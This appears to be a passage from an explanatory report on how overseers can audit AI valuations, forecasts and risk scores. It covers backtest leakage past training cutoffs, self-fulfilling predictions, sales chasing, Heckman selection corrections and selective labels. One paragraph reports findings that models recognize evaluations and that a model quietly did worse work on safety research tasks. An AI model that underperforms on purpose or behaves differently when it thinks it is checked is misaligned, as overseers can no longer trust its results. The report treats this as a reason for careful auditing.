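Overseers also rely on the *training cutoff* that a developer publishes, the date after which the model should have no knowledge. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. That discrepancy does no harm to a backtest, but knowledge of events after the stated cutoff would. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a US–China meeting on 15 November, though it could have guessed. They suggest using the model's release date as the safe limit, since developers rarely change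 a model's parameters after release. Even with that limit, a developer may add recent facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each question.

Published studies often report too little for a reader to judge the risk. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI trading systems. The question of whether the models could have been exposed to the outcomes applied to 16 of them. None of the 16 documented this fully, and 11 reported nothing relevant. Xu and colleagues selected the studies by hand, so these counts may not represent the field.

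### How much remembering is worth

One check is to compare a model's results before and after its cutoff. *MemTrial* (2026), a study of AI systems that choose investment portfolios, found that models given only a date could recall market returns from before their cutoffs, but hardly any from after. Even with the dates hidden, portfolios from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini beat an equal split across assets by 0.13 percentage points per month before the cutoff, and did worse than the equal split by 0.10 points per month afterwards. The model may have recognized the period from other clues, but markets also differed between the two periods, and Xu and colleagues point out that a drop in performance alone can't identify memorization.

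Auditors who test for leakage by comparing a model's accuracy on earlier and later questions can be badly misled. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on forecast questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff.

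Adding more backtest questions will not show how much memory has lowered a model's error, because the backtest measures only the error that remains. Zhang and Stadie use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For events before the cutoff, the observed error is *m* = *m*₀ − *L*, where *m*₀ is the error the model would have made without remembering the outcome and *L* is the error that memory removed. If *m* averages 0.15, the average of *m*₀ could be anywhere from 0.15, if there was no leakage, to the maximum of 1.

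Even a faint memory of the outcome can greatly improve a model's Brier score. Suppose that without this memory a model would give a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, memory that pulls a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome reduces the score by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). The absolute reduction is largest for surprising events, where the error without memory is large, and those are often the events on which an overseer most wants evidence of skill.

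Zhang and Stadie look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff to separate memory from legitimate knowledge, which should fade gradually. They can also compare the model with a similar one that could not have seen the outcomes. They tested the method on two copies of one model, trained on the same news-style documents except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. One document stating the outcome per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The method found a jump at the right date in the copy that had seen the outcomes and no jump in the other.

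When they applied it to commercial models, GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, measured against forecasts that ForecastBench had archived from other OpenAI models before the events. A comparison with different control models gave only 0.034, which was not clearly above zero, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They found no significant leakage in the other recent models' forecasts, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, depending on the model.

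A model may also have memorized an outcome without using it in its forecast. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) first estimates how much a model has memorized by prompting it about a company's share price with only a date, then tests whether that memory affects forecasts made from headlines. An overseer who finds evidence of memorization should run the second test before discounting the whole backtest.

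### Leaks through questions and search results

A model with no memory of the outcome can still get clues from how the test questions were chosen. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test is in 2025 can work out that the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason. Their remedy is to include only questions for which the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test.

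The choice of cases can leak information too. Xu and colleagues note that a trading system called FinCon considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across the training and test periods combined. Nobody could have applied that rule at the start of the test, because it depends on articles published during the test.

Search tools can also leak later information into an estimate. Web pages can change without a new publication date, and search engines rank old pages using later data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. An archive of dated pages helps with the changed text, but the ranking remains a problem if the search software is newer than the archive.

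Some backtests can avoid the worst of this by testing a recent period. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026), which forecasts whether announced mergers will go through, used only models with knowledge cutoffs before 31 January 2025, when its test period began. For an AI that values buildings, it is cleaner to freeze today's valuations and compare them with later sale prices. The results arrive slowly, so the operator should start before anyone needs them.

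### When the estimate changes the outcome

Freezing an estimate prevents the outcome from influencing it, but the estimate can still affect the outcome because people ask for valuations and risk scores intending to act on them.

Suppose an AI values ten similar buildings at $10.0 million each, and their owners refuse to sell for less. The best offer is $8.9 million for each of nine buildings and $10.2 million for the tenth. Only the tenth sells, so the sales record shows a signed error of +2%, even though the ten best offers average $9.03 million, almost 10% below the valuation. The overvaluation prevented the sales that would have revealed it. The valuation can also move the price directly, if the buyer and seller both use it as their starting point and settle nearby.

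The valuation in the second case is *self-fulfilling*, meaning that it helps cause the outcome that appears to confirm it. The same can happen in lending when a model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate as a result, and the higher payments lead to the default that the model predicted.

A warning can be *self-defeating*. Imagine 100 hospital patients who each have a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra care. A model estimates this risk correctly, the staff respond, and the extra care halves the risk. Twenty patients deteriorate, so the model appears to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. If the operator trains a new model on these results, the new model will estimate the risk for such patients at 20%. The hospital may then stop giving them extra care, which would return their risk to 40%.

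The first remedy is to define which risk the estimate refers to. The risk without extra care differs from the risk once staff have seen the warning, and the hospital's records measure only the second. To learn about the first, the operator can run the model for a time and store its estimates without showing them to anyone who could act on them. This is easiest to justify before launch, when staff would not have had the warnings anyway.

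After launch, the operator could withhold some estimates at random and compare outcomes between cases with and without them. In the hospital example, 40% of patients would deteriorate without a warning and 20% with one, which would confirm the estimate and measure the benefit of giving it. But withholding a credible warning from a hospital would be hard to defend. Withholding property valuations would be easier to defend. An operator could keep a sample of them from owners, buyers and their brokers until they had signed a contract. The owners could not use those valuations in the meantime, and the parties might still have other appraisals.

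### Sales chasing and other special treatment

Local governments in the United States tax property according to its assessed value. They check the assessors with *ratio studies*, which divide the assessed values of sold properties by their sale prices. An assessor can make this check unreliable by *sales chasing*, which the Indiana Administrative Code, in *"Sales chasing" defined*, describes as using a sale to trigger a new assessment at or near the sale price.

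Suppose a town assesses 1,000 houses at 80% of their market value, and 80 of them sell. The assessor then raises those 80 assessments to the sale prices. The ratio study now shows perfect accuracy, but the other 920 assessments are still 20% too low. The buyer of a sold house pays 25% more tax than the owner of an identical unsold house.

This need not be deliberate. Another rule in the Indiana Administrative Code describes assessors who adjust a property's recorded characteristics until its value fits the price. It also describes a subtler form, in which assessors update the records of sold properties but not those of unsold ones. For example, if a sale reveals a renovated kitchen, the assessor may add it to the record. The same formula then values sold houses more accurately than unsold ones, whose kitchens nobody has inspected.

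The main test for sales chasing compares how much the assessor changed the values of sold and unsold properties. The draft *Standard on Ratio Studies* (International Association of Assessing Officers, 2026) recommends comparing the median percentage changes after excluding properties that have physically changed. If the median increase is 10% for sold properties and 4% for unsold ones, and the difference is statistically significant, sales chasing is likely. The draft sets the tolerance at 5 percentage points because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large sample.

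An overall comparison of sold and unsold houses can raise a false alarm. Suppose 60 of 200 houses in a new neighborhood sell, and 20 of 800 in an old one. The assessor raises every value by 12% in the new neighborhood and by 2% in the old one, without looking at who sold. The median change is 12% for the sold houses and 2% for the unsold ones, because most of the sold houses are in the new neighborhood and most of the unsold ones are in the old one. Within each neighborhood, the difference is zero. An IAAO (2017) conference presentation recommends running the test at the most specific level possible to avoid this problem.

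As another test, the assessor's office calculates one ratio study from sales it could have known about and a second from sales after the last date for changing values. If the first looks much better, the IAAO draft advises rejecting it and keeping the second, which the assessor could not have influenced.

An AI's operator can chase sales by accident. If last year's 80 sale prices go into the training data for the next model, it may value those 80 buildings well and the other 920 no better than before. The IAAO draft warns that overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training cases, can have the same practical effect as sales chasing. The assessors' tests can be applied almost unchanged to an AI that values property. The operator can compare how far the new version moved its estimates for sold and unsold buildings of the same kind, and score it only on sales that came after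 its training data. The IAAO draft does not cover using these tests on risk scores or forecasts.

Some models may treat checked cases differently even without help from the operator. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that models often recognize that they may be in an evaluation. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some safety research tasks without saying so. Neither finding concerns valuations or forecasts, or shows that a model would value a building more carefully because it expected a check. But they give an overseer reason to doubt that results on an obvious test will carry over to ordinary work.

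The IAAO draft recommends keeping the audit sample secret from assessors until their values are final. An AI's overseer can do the same by choosing cases from ordinary work after the model has produced its estimates. Later sales also provide a sample that is hard to predict, since on 1 January nobody knows which 80 buildings will sell, apart from those already on the market. If the check is a second valuation, as in some random audits, the second valuer should not see the AI's figure. The IAAO draft warns that a valuer who knows the first estimate may move closer to it, even unconsciously.

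### What to put in a frozen record

A frozen estimate is only as good as the record around it. For one building in the running example, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimate | Market value of $10.0 million on 1 January |
| Model version | Exact version, release date, stated training cutoff, instructions, settings and tools |
| Inputs | Saved copies of the leases, comparable sales and search results, with the date each became available |
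| Time stamps | When the model produced the estimate; later, the dates of the first offer, the contract and the completed sale |
| Access | Who saw the estimate before the contract, and what they did with it |
| Resolution rule | Net price in an open-market sale by 31 December, with a named market adjustment; forced and portfolio sales do not count |

The model version has to be stated exactly because one product name can cover several versions. Xu and colleagues consider a study's reporting adequate on this point if the study identifies the version and training boundary for every model and test period, or uses a model trained only on text from before the test. An operator who changes the model's version or instructions should start a new series of estimates.

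Saved inputs matter because the originals may change. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated 14 January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October. Any notes the AI keeps between tasks also need dates, since a note written after a sale can carry the price into a later estimate.

The outcome should be dated from when someone could first have known it. A building's price may be settled months before the sale is complete, so an estimate made between the contract and the completion does not count as frozen before the outcome, even though it precedes the official sale date. To show that nobody altered a file later, the operator can publish its *hash*, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. Manchuliantsau's paper gives the opening characters of the hashes for its score files. A hash does not prove when the operator made the file, so it is best to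 deposit the hash with an outsider on the day the file is made.

The resolution rule should also specify which version of a figure counts. Qian and colleagues scored the models against economic data as first published, because agencies later revise the data. Company accounts can change too. In November 2001 Enron restated its earnings from 1997 onward, and Paleka and colleagues cite a finding that many databases no longer show the original numbers. A forecast made in 2000 could be right or wrong depending on which version is used.

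In a review of 44 studies, Nirujan and colleagues found many proposals for audit logs and records of where data came from, but fewer evaluations of them in realistic working conditions.

The operator must also keep the estimates that turn out to be poor. Xu and colleagues report that FinMem's developers chose the trading system's risk setting after seeing which one earned the highest return during the test. An operator who freezes valuations from ten models and presents the best one a year later does much the same, because it chooses among the estimates after seeing the outcome. The record should therefore name the main model at the start.

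## When the assets that sell differ from those that do not

An overseer who freezes 1,000 valuations and hides every price from the model can still misjudge it from 80 sales, because owners choose which buildings to sell. If their choice depends partly on something the record leaves out, such as an unusually good offer, the outcomes are missing not at random, and reweighting the sales cannot make them representative. Economists have studied this kind of selection since the 1970s, and their models show how misleading the sales can be and what an analyst would need to know to correct for it.

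### Two reservation prices

*Controlling for the Impact of Variable Liquidity* (Fisher, Gatzlaff and colleagues, 2003) models the sale of buildings in NCREIF's database. Every owner has a *reservation price*, the lowest they would accept, and every potential buyer has one too, the highest they would pay. A building sells only if the buyer's reservation price is at least as high as the owner's.

*Revisiting supply and demand indexes in real estate* (Van Dijk, Geltner and van de Minne, 2018) later applied the model to individual cities. The model splits each reservation price into a general market level, an amount explained by the building's recorded characteristics, and a remainder (ε_b for the buyer and ε_s for the owner). The remainders cover everything missing from the record, such as a leaking roof or an owner's fondness for the building. The model sets the sale price at the midpoint between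 the two reservation prices.

The unrecorded part of the price is therefore (ε_b + ε_s)/2, and the unrecorded influence on whether the asset sells is ε_b − ε_s. Both contain the same two terms, so they are usually correlated.

Suppose five buildings look identical on paper. No owner will accept less than $10.5 million, and the most any buyer will pay for each building is $9.0, $9.5, $10.0, $10.5 and $11.0 million respectively. Only the last two sell. If each sale price is the midpoint between the owner's and buyer's limits, those two sell for an average of about $10.6 million, while the midpoints for all five average $10.25 million. Now suppose instead that no buyer will pay more than $9.5 million and the owners' limits run from $9.0 million to $11.0 million in steps of $0.5 million. Two buildings again sell, but for an average of about $9.4 million, while the midpoints for all five average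 $9.75 million.

Sold buildings fetch more than the rest would when buyers' limits vary more than owners', and less when owners' limits vary more. If buyers and owners meet at random, the correlation between the unrecorded part of the price and the push toward a sale is

ρ = (σ_b² − σ_s²) / (σ_b² + σ_s²),

where σ_b and σ_s are the standard deviations of ε_b and ε_s.

The assets that sell can be worse than those that do not, which makes ρ negative. Van Dijk and colleagues estimated a negative effect for Phoenix between 2005 and mid-2017, which means that buildings sold there for less than comparable unsold ones would have. Their estimate for New York was also negative, but its 95% interval included zero.

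### How wrong an unbiased AI can look

The same reasoning applies to an AI's errors if we count the AI's estimate as part of the record. Let σ be the standard deviation of the signed errors across all 1,000 buildings, including those that would come to light only if the other 920 sold. Let ρ be the correlation between a building's signed error and the unrecorded push toward selling it. If both follow a bell curve, and every building looks equally likely to sell on paper, the average signed error on the sold buildings differs from the average for the whole stock by

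bias = ρσλ.

The last term, λ, is the average push among the buildings that sold, in standard deviations. When 8% of buildings sell, they are the ones whose push exceeds 1.41 standard deviations. Then λ is the height of the bell curve at that cutoff divided by the share sold, or 0.149 ÷ 0.08 = 1.86.

A reasonable figure for σ is 16%, since on a bell curve that gives an average absolute error of nearly 13%, close to what Cannon and Cole found for appraisals. Suppose the AI is unbiased over the whole stock. If ρ is 0.1, the sold buildings will fetch on average about 3% more than the AI's figures (0.1 × 16% × 1.86). If ρ is 0.5, they will fetch about 15% more. The errors on the unsold buildings offset this, but there are so many of these buildings that their average signed error is only −0.3% in the first case and −1.3% in the second.

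The effect the formula describes can also hide a real error. If the signed error averages −15% over the whole stock and ρ is 0.5, the sales will show almost no bias.

| Share of buildings sold | λ | Bias if ρ = 0.1 | Bias if ρ = 0.3 | Bias if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.42 | 3.9 points | 11.6 points | 19.4 points |
| 8% | 1.86 | 3.0 points | 8.9 points | 14.9 points |
| 17% | 1.49 | 2.4 points | 7.1 points | 11.9 points |
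| 50% | 0.80 | 1.3 points | 3.8 points | 6.4 points |

The table, which uses a σ of 16% throughout, shows that the bias falls only slowly as more buildings sell. Roughly doubling the share sold, from 8% to 17% of the stock, removes only a fifth of the bias. The value of ρ matters far more. In the reservation-price model, a ρ of 0.1 requires the standard deviation of buyers' limits to be only 11% larger than that of owners' limits, while a ρ of 0.5 requires it to be 73% larger.

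We cannot tell from the 80 sales which value is right. If the AI is unbiased and ρ is 0.5, the signed errors on the sold buildings average +15%, with a standard deviation of 14%. An AI that undervalues the whole stock by that much, with no selection problem, can produce errors with the same average and standard deviation. The two sets of errors would differ only in skew, and so slightly that even 8,000 sales would probably not be enough to detect the difference.

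An overseer can still calculate how strong selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the 80 signed errors average −10%, ignoring sampling error. An unbiased AI could have produced that result only if ρ were about −0.34, because −0.34 × 16% × 1.86 is about −10%. In the reservation-price model, the variance of owners' limits would then have to be about twice the variance of buyers' limits. Someone who knows the market may be able to judge whether that is plausible.

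### Heckman's correction

To estimate ρσ instead of guessing it, an analyst needs information about the cases without outcomes. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, showed how to use it. He applied the method to women's employment, where researchers see a wage only for women who have a job. His insight was that a regression on the selected cases goes wrong in a familiar way, by omitting a relevant variable. The missing variable is λ, so the analyst calculates it and puts it in. For the AI's valuations, the procedure would be:

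1. Model which buildings sell. Fit a *probit*, a regression that uses the bell curve to predict a yes-or-no result, to all 1,000 buildings. This gives each building a probability of selling.
2. Convert each sold building's probability into its own λ, which statisticians call the *inverse Mills ratio*. A building with a 20% chance of selling gets 1.40, and one with a 5% chance gets 2.06. The less likely a sale looked on paper, the stronger the unrecorded push behind it must have been.
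3. Regress the signed errors of the sold buildings on λ: signed error = *a* + ρσλ + noise. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ. The constant, *a*, estimates the average signed error over the whole stock.

In the simplest case, there are two kinds of owner. Suppose funds that must close within a few years own 200 of the buildings and sell 20% of them, while other owners hold the remaining 800 and sell 5%, so each group accounts for 40 sales. The signed errors average +11.2% for the closing funds and +16.5% for the other owners, so by a simple average the AI appears to undervalue buildings by about 14%.

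The two groups differ by 5.3 points in average error and by 0.66 in λ, so ρσ is about 8%. Subtracting 8% × 1.40 from the first group's average error of 11.2% leaves zero, and the same calculation gives zero for the second group, so the AI is unbiased according to the correction.

The corrected figure is very imprecise. With 40 sales in each group, its 95% interval runs from roughly −17% to +17%. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 2,400 sales.

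The example also assumes that the closing date affects whether a building sells but not its price, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*. This assumption may well fail here, because a fund in a hurry may accept a lower price. Part of the 5.3-point gap would then be a discount for haste, which the correction would wrongly count as selection.

Without such a variable, an analyst can still run the regression, but λ will then depend only on characteristics that may also affect the signed error. Over much of its range, λ is close to a straight-line function of those characteristics, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from theirs. *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique* (Puhani, 2000) reviewed simulation studies of the method and recommended checking for this overlap before choosing an estimator. Where the overlap is severe, an ordinary regression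 on the observed cases is more robust than the correction.

The bell curve is also an assumption, and the correction depends heavily on it when 8% of buildings are used to represent the other 92%. If the true distribution has a different shape, the calculated λ is wrong, and so is the corrected average.

The first step requires records on the buildings that did not sell. Researchers often lack these records, but an AI's operator already has them, because the AI needed them to value those buildings.

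### Start-ups and paintings

Like buildings, venture capital and collectibles change hands irregularly in private deals, according to *Controlling for Variable Liquidity and Selection Bias* (2002), an earlier version of the study by Fisher, Gatzlaff and colleagues. Researchers have found much larger selection effects for both than for buildings.

In *The risk and return of venture capital*, Cochrane (2005) studied more than 16,000 investments in 7,765 start-ups between 1987 and June 2000. Outsiders learn what a start-up is worth only when it raises more money, goes public or finds a buyer, and all three are more likely after its value has risen. Cochrane could measure the return from investment to public listing or acquisition for only about 22% of the investments. Another 45.5% were in companies still private at the end of the period.

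Cochrane explains his correction with an extreme case. In it, every start-up goes public as soon as its value has grown tenfold. Every measured return is then tenfold, whatever the typical start-up earns, so we can learn only the threshold from the returns. We can learn more from the number of listings. If 10% of start-ups go public within a year, then the best 10% of one-year returns begin at tenfold. Listings in later years give more points on the distribution of returns, and from these we can work out the average return and its spread. Cochrane's full model replaces the threshold with a probability of going public that rises smoothly with value, and it also accounts for companies that fail.

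The correction reduced the average log return (the natural logarithm of final value divided by initial value) from 108% to 15%, and the average ordinary return from 698% to 59%. These comparisons overstate the effect of selection because the uncorrected figures cover the whole period from investment to exit, while the corrected ones are yearly rates.

*Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies* (Korteweg and Sorensen, 2011) uses 5,501 financing rounds from 1,934 companies to measure *alpha*, the return beyond what a company's exposure to the stock market would explain. Alpha was between 5.2% and 7.9% per month without a correction for selection, depending on the method, and between 3.3% and 3.5% with one. The effect of selection is still large, but much smaller than Cochrane's headline figures suggest.

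For their exclusion restriction, Korteweg and Sorensen used the time since a company last raised money. A start-up usually raises enough to last a year or two, so a new valuation becomes more likely as the money runs out, then less likely after several years without funding. They argue that this waiting time does not predict changes in value if investors have already taken everything they know into account, but acknowledge that they cannot test whether investors are that rational. They did test their assumption of a bell curve by replacing it with mixtures of up to four bell curves, and the results hardly changed.

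The two studies' risk estimates differ. Korteweg and Sorensen put the average *beta*, the sensitivity of a start-up's value to the stock market, at 2.8. Cochrane's most comparable estimates average 0.6, even though he used an earlier version of the same data. Both corrections lowered the estimated return, but they would lead an investor to very different conclusions about how much to put into start-ups.

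Art falls between start-ups and property. *Does it Pay to Invest in Art?* (Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren, 2016) analyzed 32,928 paintings that sold more than once between 1960 and 2013. Correcting for selection cut the average annual return from 8.7% to 6.3%. A painting bought for $100,000 would be worth about $230,000 after ten years at 8.7%, compared with about $184,000 at 6.3%. The correction also lowered the *Sharpe ratio*, which measures return above a safe investment per unit of risk, from 0.27 to 0.11. An earlier draft of the paper (Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren, 2013) used 20,538 paintings sold between 1972 and 2010 and found a larger correction, from 10% to 6.5%.

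They also found that paintings that have risen or fallen a lot in value are more likely to sell than those in between, so the chance of a sale follows a lopsided V. The basic Heckman model rules this out, because it assumes that the chance of a sale either only rises or only falls as the unrecorded part of the price rises. An AI's overseer could face the same pattern if owners sell both their best and their worst buildings. The average signed error on the sales might then be close to the average for the stock, while the average absolute error would be higher than the stock's.

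### Why property indexes changed so little

Fisher and colleagues applied the correction to 3,138 NCREIF properties that sold between 1982 and 2001 and to 27,254 yearly records of properties that did not. Haurin, a co-author of the study, summarizes its results in *US commercial real estate indices*. Between 1984 and 2001, the sales-based price index grew by an average of 0.76% a year before the correction and 0.52% after it. The yearly changes in the two versions had a correlation of 0.95, and Haurin calls the effect on the index "relatively slight". In *An Empirical Study of Sample-Selection Bias in Indices of Commercial Real Estate*, Munneke and Slade (2000) also found selection bias in Phoenix office prices, but correcting it did not significantly change their price indexes.

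Part of the explanation is that σ is much smaller for buildings than for start-ups. Cochrane estimates that a start-up's log return has a standard deviation of 89% a year. With 22% of outcomes observed, λ is 1.35, and a ρ of 0.5 would produce a bias of about 60 points after one year, compared with 15 points for the buildings in the running example. Good records reduce σ further. Van Dijk and colleagues note that the method of Fisher and colleagues relies on detailed property characteristics or assessed values, and a recent appraisal reflects most of the differences that set buildings' prices apart.

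A price index measures change, so a constant bias cancels out. If sold buildings fetch 15% more than the others would in both 2025 and 2026, the index is too high in both years but shows the right growth between them. This could be why Munneke and Slade found bias in the prices but little in the indexes. The bias does not cancel out this way for start-ups and paintings, because the chance of seeing a price depends on the return itself.

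An AI's overseer is in a worse position than the index's users, because the overseer needs to know the level.

Selection can also change direction over time. Haurin infers from the corrected index that NCREIF's members tended to sell their losers in the slump of the early 1990s and their winners in the upswing of the late 1990s. He suggests that conservative institutions may prefer to shed poor buildings in a slump, then sell their best ones later to repair their results. These opposite effects partly cancel when averaged over the whole period, but an AI launched during a slump will face only one of them.

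Phoenix shows how large the effect can be within one cycle. Data from van Dijk and colleagues show that about 4.2% of the city's commercial properties sold per quarter in 2006 and only 0.7% in 2009. This drop raises λ from 2.13 to 2.79. With their estimate of −0.31 for the city's ρσ, it implies that selection alone lowered sale prices by about 18% over those three years. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 31%, but even a 5% fall would matter to a lender.

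All of these studies corrected returns or price indexes. None estimated ρ for the errors of a human or AI valuer, so an overseer cannot use them to choose a column of the table. They do suggest that selection could distort an AI's apparent accuracy more when it values start-ups from sparse records than when it values well-documented buildings. With the start-ups, selection alone could make the AI look excellent or terrible.

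### When buildings stop selling

Even a perfect correction doesn't settle what an unsold building is worth. The model values it at the midpoint between the buyer's and the owner's reservation prices, but neither would trade at that price, because the buyer's limit is below the owner's.

This matters most in a slump, when many owners refuse to sell. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a crisis in which prices fall by 30% while the number of sales falls by 60%. The 30% covers only completed sales, and an owner who wanted to sell as easily as before the crisis would have had to accept an even lower price. Fisher and colleagues use the term *constant-liquidity value* for the price that would keep the ease of selling the same over time.

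They estimate it from the number of sales. Sales fall when buyers lower their reservation prices faster than owners do. To restore the normal rate of sales, owners would have to lower their own reservation prices by as much as buyers have, so the constant-liquidity value follows buyers' reservation prices.

In the running example, if the share of buildings sold falls by 60%, from 8% to 3.2%, the cutoff for a sale rises from 1.41 to 1.85 standard deviations, a shift of 0.45. Multiplying this shift by σ, which is 16%, gives a price difference of about 7%. Buyers' limits are therefore about 7% lower than completed deals suggest, which puts them 35% below their old level instead of 30%, while owners' limits have fallen by only 25%.

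An AI that followed completed deals exactly would report a fall of 30%. Its valuations would be right for the buildings that sold, but about 7% too high for a fund that had to sell at the normal pace.

In New York, buyers' reservation prices fell by 29% during the financial crisis and owners' by 17%. In Phoenix, buyers' fell by 46% and owners' by 40%. Van Dijk and colleagues found that buyers' prices began falling a year before owners' in both cities. There is a similar pattern in the NCREIF data over a longer period. From 1984 to 2001, the constant-liquidity index had an annual volatility of 12.1%, against 9.6% for the ordinary index of sale prices and 5.2% for the appraisal-based index. Haurin reports that appraisals turned last, well after the constant-liquidity index.

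Prices and sales do not always move together. In the last years of their data, 2016 and 2017, van Dijk and colleagues found sales falling while prices held steady or rose, a pattern they describe as rare. It happened because owners had raised the minimum they would accept faster than buyers had raised the maximum they would pay. In such a market, an AI that follows completed deals would again be too optimistic for anyone who has to sell quickly, even though prices have not fallen.

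Haurin argues that a measure of value should hold the ease of selling constant. Such a measure suits a fund whose investors can demand their money back, but it may be too pessimistic for an owner who can wait. New York's prices passed their pre-crisis level in 2013, so owners there who refused low offers in 2009 had to wait about four years for prices to recover. In Phoenix, prices were still below their old peak in mid-2017. A rule for scoring an AI's valuations should therefore include how long the owner can wait for a buyer.

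## When decisions determine which outcomes are seen

Owners decide whether to sell for many reasons, most of them unrelated to an appraiser's error. In lending, criminal justice and medicine, the connection is closer because someone acts on a prediction, and that action determines whether anyone will observe the predicted outcome. A lender refuses the applicants it expects to default, so it never learns whether they would have. Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, where a "label" is a recorded outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) because they wanted to know whether an algorithm could predict better than judges.

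### Bail, credit and medical tests

An American judge deciding on bail has to predict whether the defendant will come back for the court date. The court finds out whether the prediction was right only if the judge releases the defendant, because a defendant in jail can't miss the date.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) separates outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that occur only after an acceptance. A patient's artery is blocked or clear whether or not anyone tests it, but a refused applicant has no loan to default on. The ground truth for that applicant is whether they would have defaulted on a hypothetical loan, which depends on its size and interest rate. A risk score for refused applicants therefore has no checkable target until somebody states the terms of the loan.

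Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called *verification bias*, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer note in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when the result of a first test influences who gets the definitive one. Suppose an AI reads the scans of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. It flags 80 of those 100, and 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors then order the definitive test for everyone flagged and for a random tenth of the rest.

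| Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all tested | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged, tested | 2 | 81 |
| Not flagged, never tested | 18 | 729 |

The AI flagged 80 of the 82 confirmed cases in the hospital's records, so it appears to catch 98% of the disease, when it actually catches 80%. The same selection of patients makes it appear to clear only 47% of healthy patients (81 of 171), when it actually clears 90%.

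### When the decision-maker knows more than the record

These errors are easy to correct if the doctors really choose at random. They are harder to correct when the decision-maker acts on something that isn't in the record. A judge sees the defendant in person, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a Bureau of Justice Assistance digest for US courts and police, gives the defendant's demeanor as an example of what may sway the decision.

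A judge is deciding which of 200 defendants with identical records to release. The judge releases the 100 who seem reliable, and 10 of them miss their court date. Of the 100 kept in jail, 40 would have missed it. An AI that has only the record estimates a 10% risk for all 200. That exactly matches the rate among the released defendants, but only because the judge was good at picking out the reliable ones. If the court then lets the AI decide and it releases all 200, 50 of them (25%) will miss their date.

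If the judge's impressions did not help predict risk, both halves would carry the same risk and the AI's 10% estimate would be right. The court's data would look the same whether or not the impressions helped.

In lending, the applicant's decision also affects which outcomes are seen. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) point out in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that an applicant may turn down a loan because another bank has offered a better one. If the safest applicants get the best offers elsewhere, the people who take the loan are riskier than their records suggest. The lender's own screening has the opposite effect, so the direction of the overall bias isn't obvious.

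### When the AI makes the decision itself

When an AI approves or refuses loans, its decisions determine which of its predictions can be checked. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a lender publishes a model, applicants may change their behavior in response, the model scores each of them, and the lender sees repayment outcomes only for those who score above a cutoff.

If the AI decides alone and the lender logs every input, the outcomes are missing at random, but the lender has none below the cutoff to learn from.

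The mistakes that are discovered are also one-sided. Suppose an AI refuses loans to applicants whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, and it estimates taxi drivers' risk at 5% when it is really 30%. It approves them, many default, and the next version of the model learns from the losses. Now suppose it estimates their risk at 30% when it is really 5%. It refuses them all, the next version has no new data on taxi drivers, and the mistake can persist indefinitely. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates of risk but leaves overestimates in place, while the record on approved loans keeps improving.

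### Worst-case bounds

An overseer can put bounds on the outcome rate for a whole population without assuming anything about how the selection worked. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan, the lender approves 600, and 30 of those (5%) default. The other 400 might all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the default rate for the 1,000 lies between 3% (30 ÷ 1,000) and 43% (430 ÷ 1,000). The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind from 1989 onward.

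The range is 40 points wide because 40% of applicants have no outcome. It would be just as wide for a lender with a million applicants and the same approval rate.

If an AI made these decisions, we can bound its accuracy in the same way by treating each approval as a prediction of repayment and each refusal as a prediction of default. Its predictions were correct for 570 of the 600 approved applicants. We don't know how many of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 57%, if none would have, to 97%, if all would have. Counting only the approved applicants gives 95%.

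These calculations work because a default rate can't go below 0% or above 100%. Errors in property valuations have no such limits, so the overseer has to assume a maximum. In the running example of 1,000 buildings, suppose the 80 sales show no bias and every unsold building's value is within 30% of its valuation. The average signed error for all the buildings could then be anything from −27.6% to +27.6%.

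Such ranges are often too wide to act on. Each of the following methods narrows them by adding an assumption, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption. The Heckman correction from the previous section also narrows them, by assuming a bell curve.

### Weighting by the chance of observation

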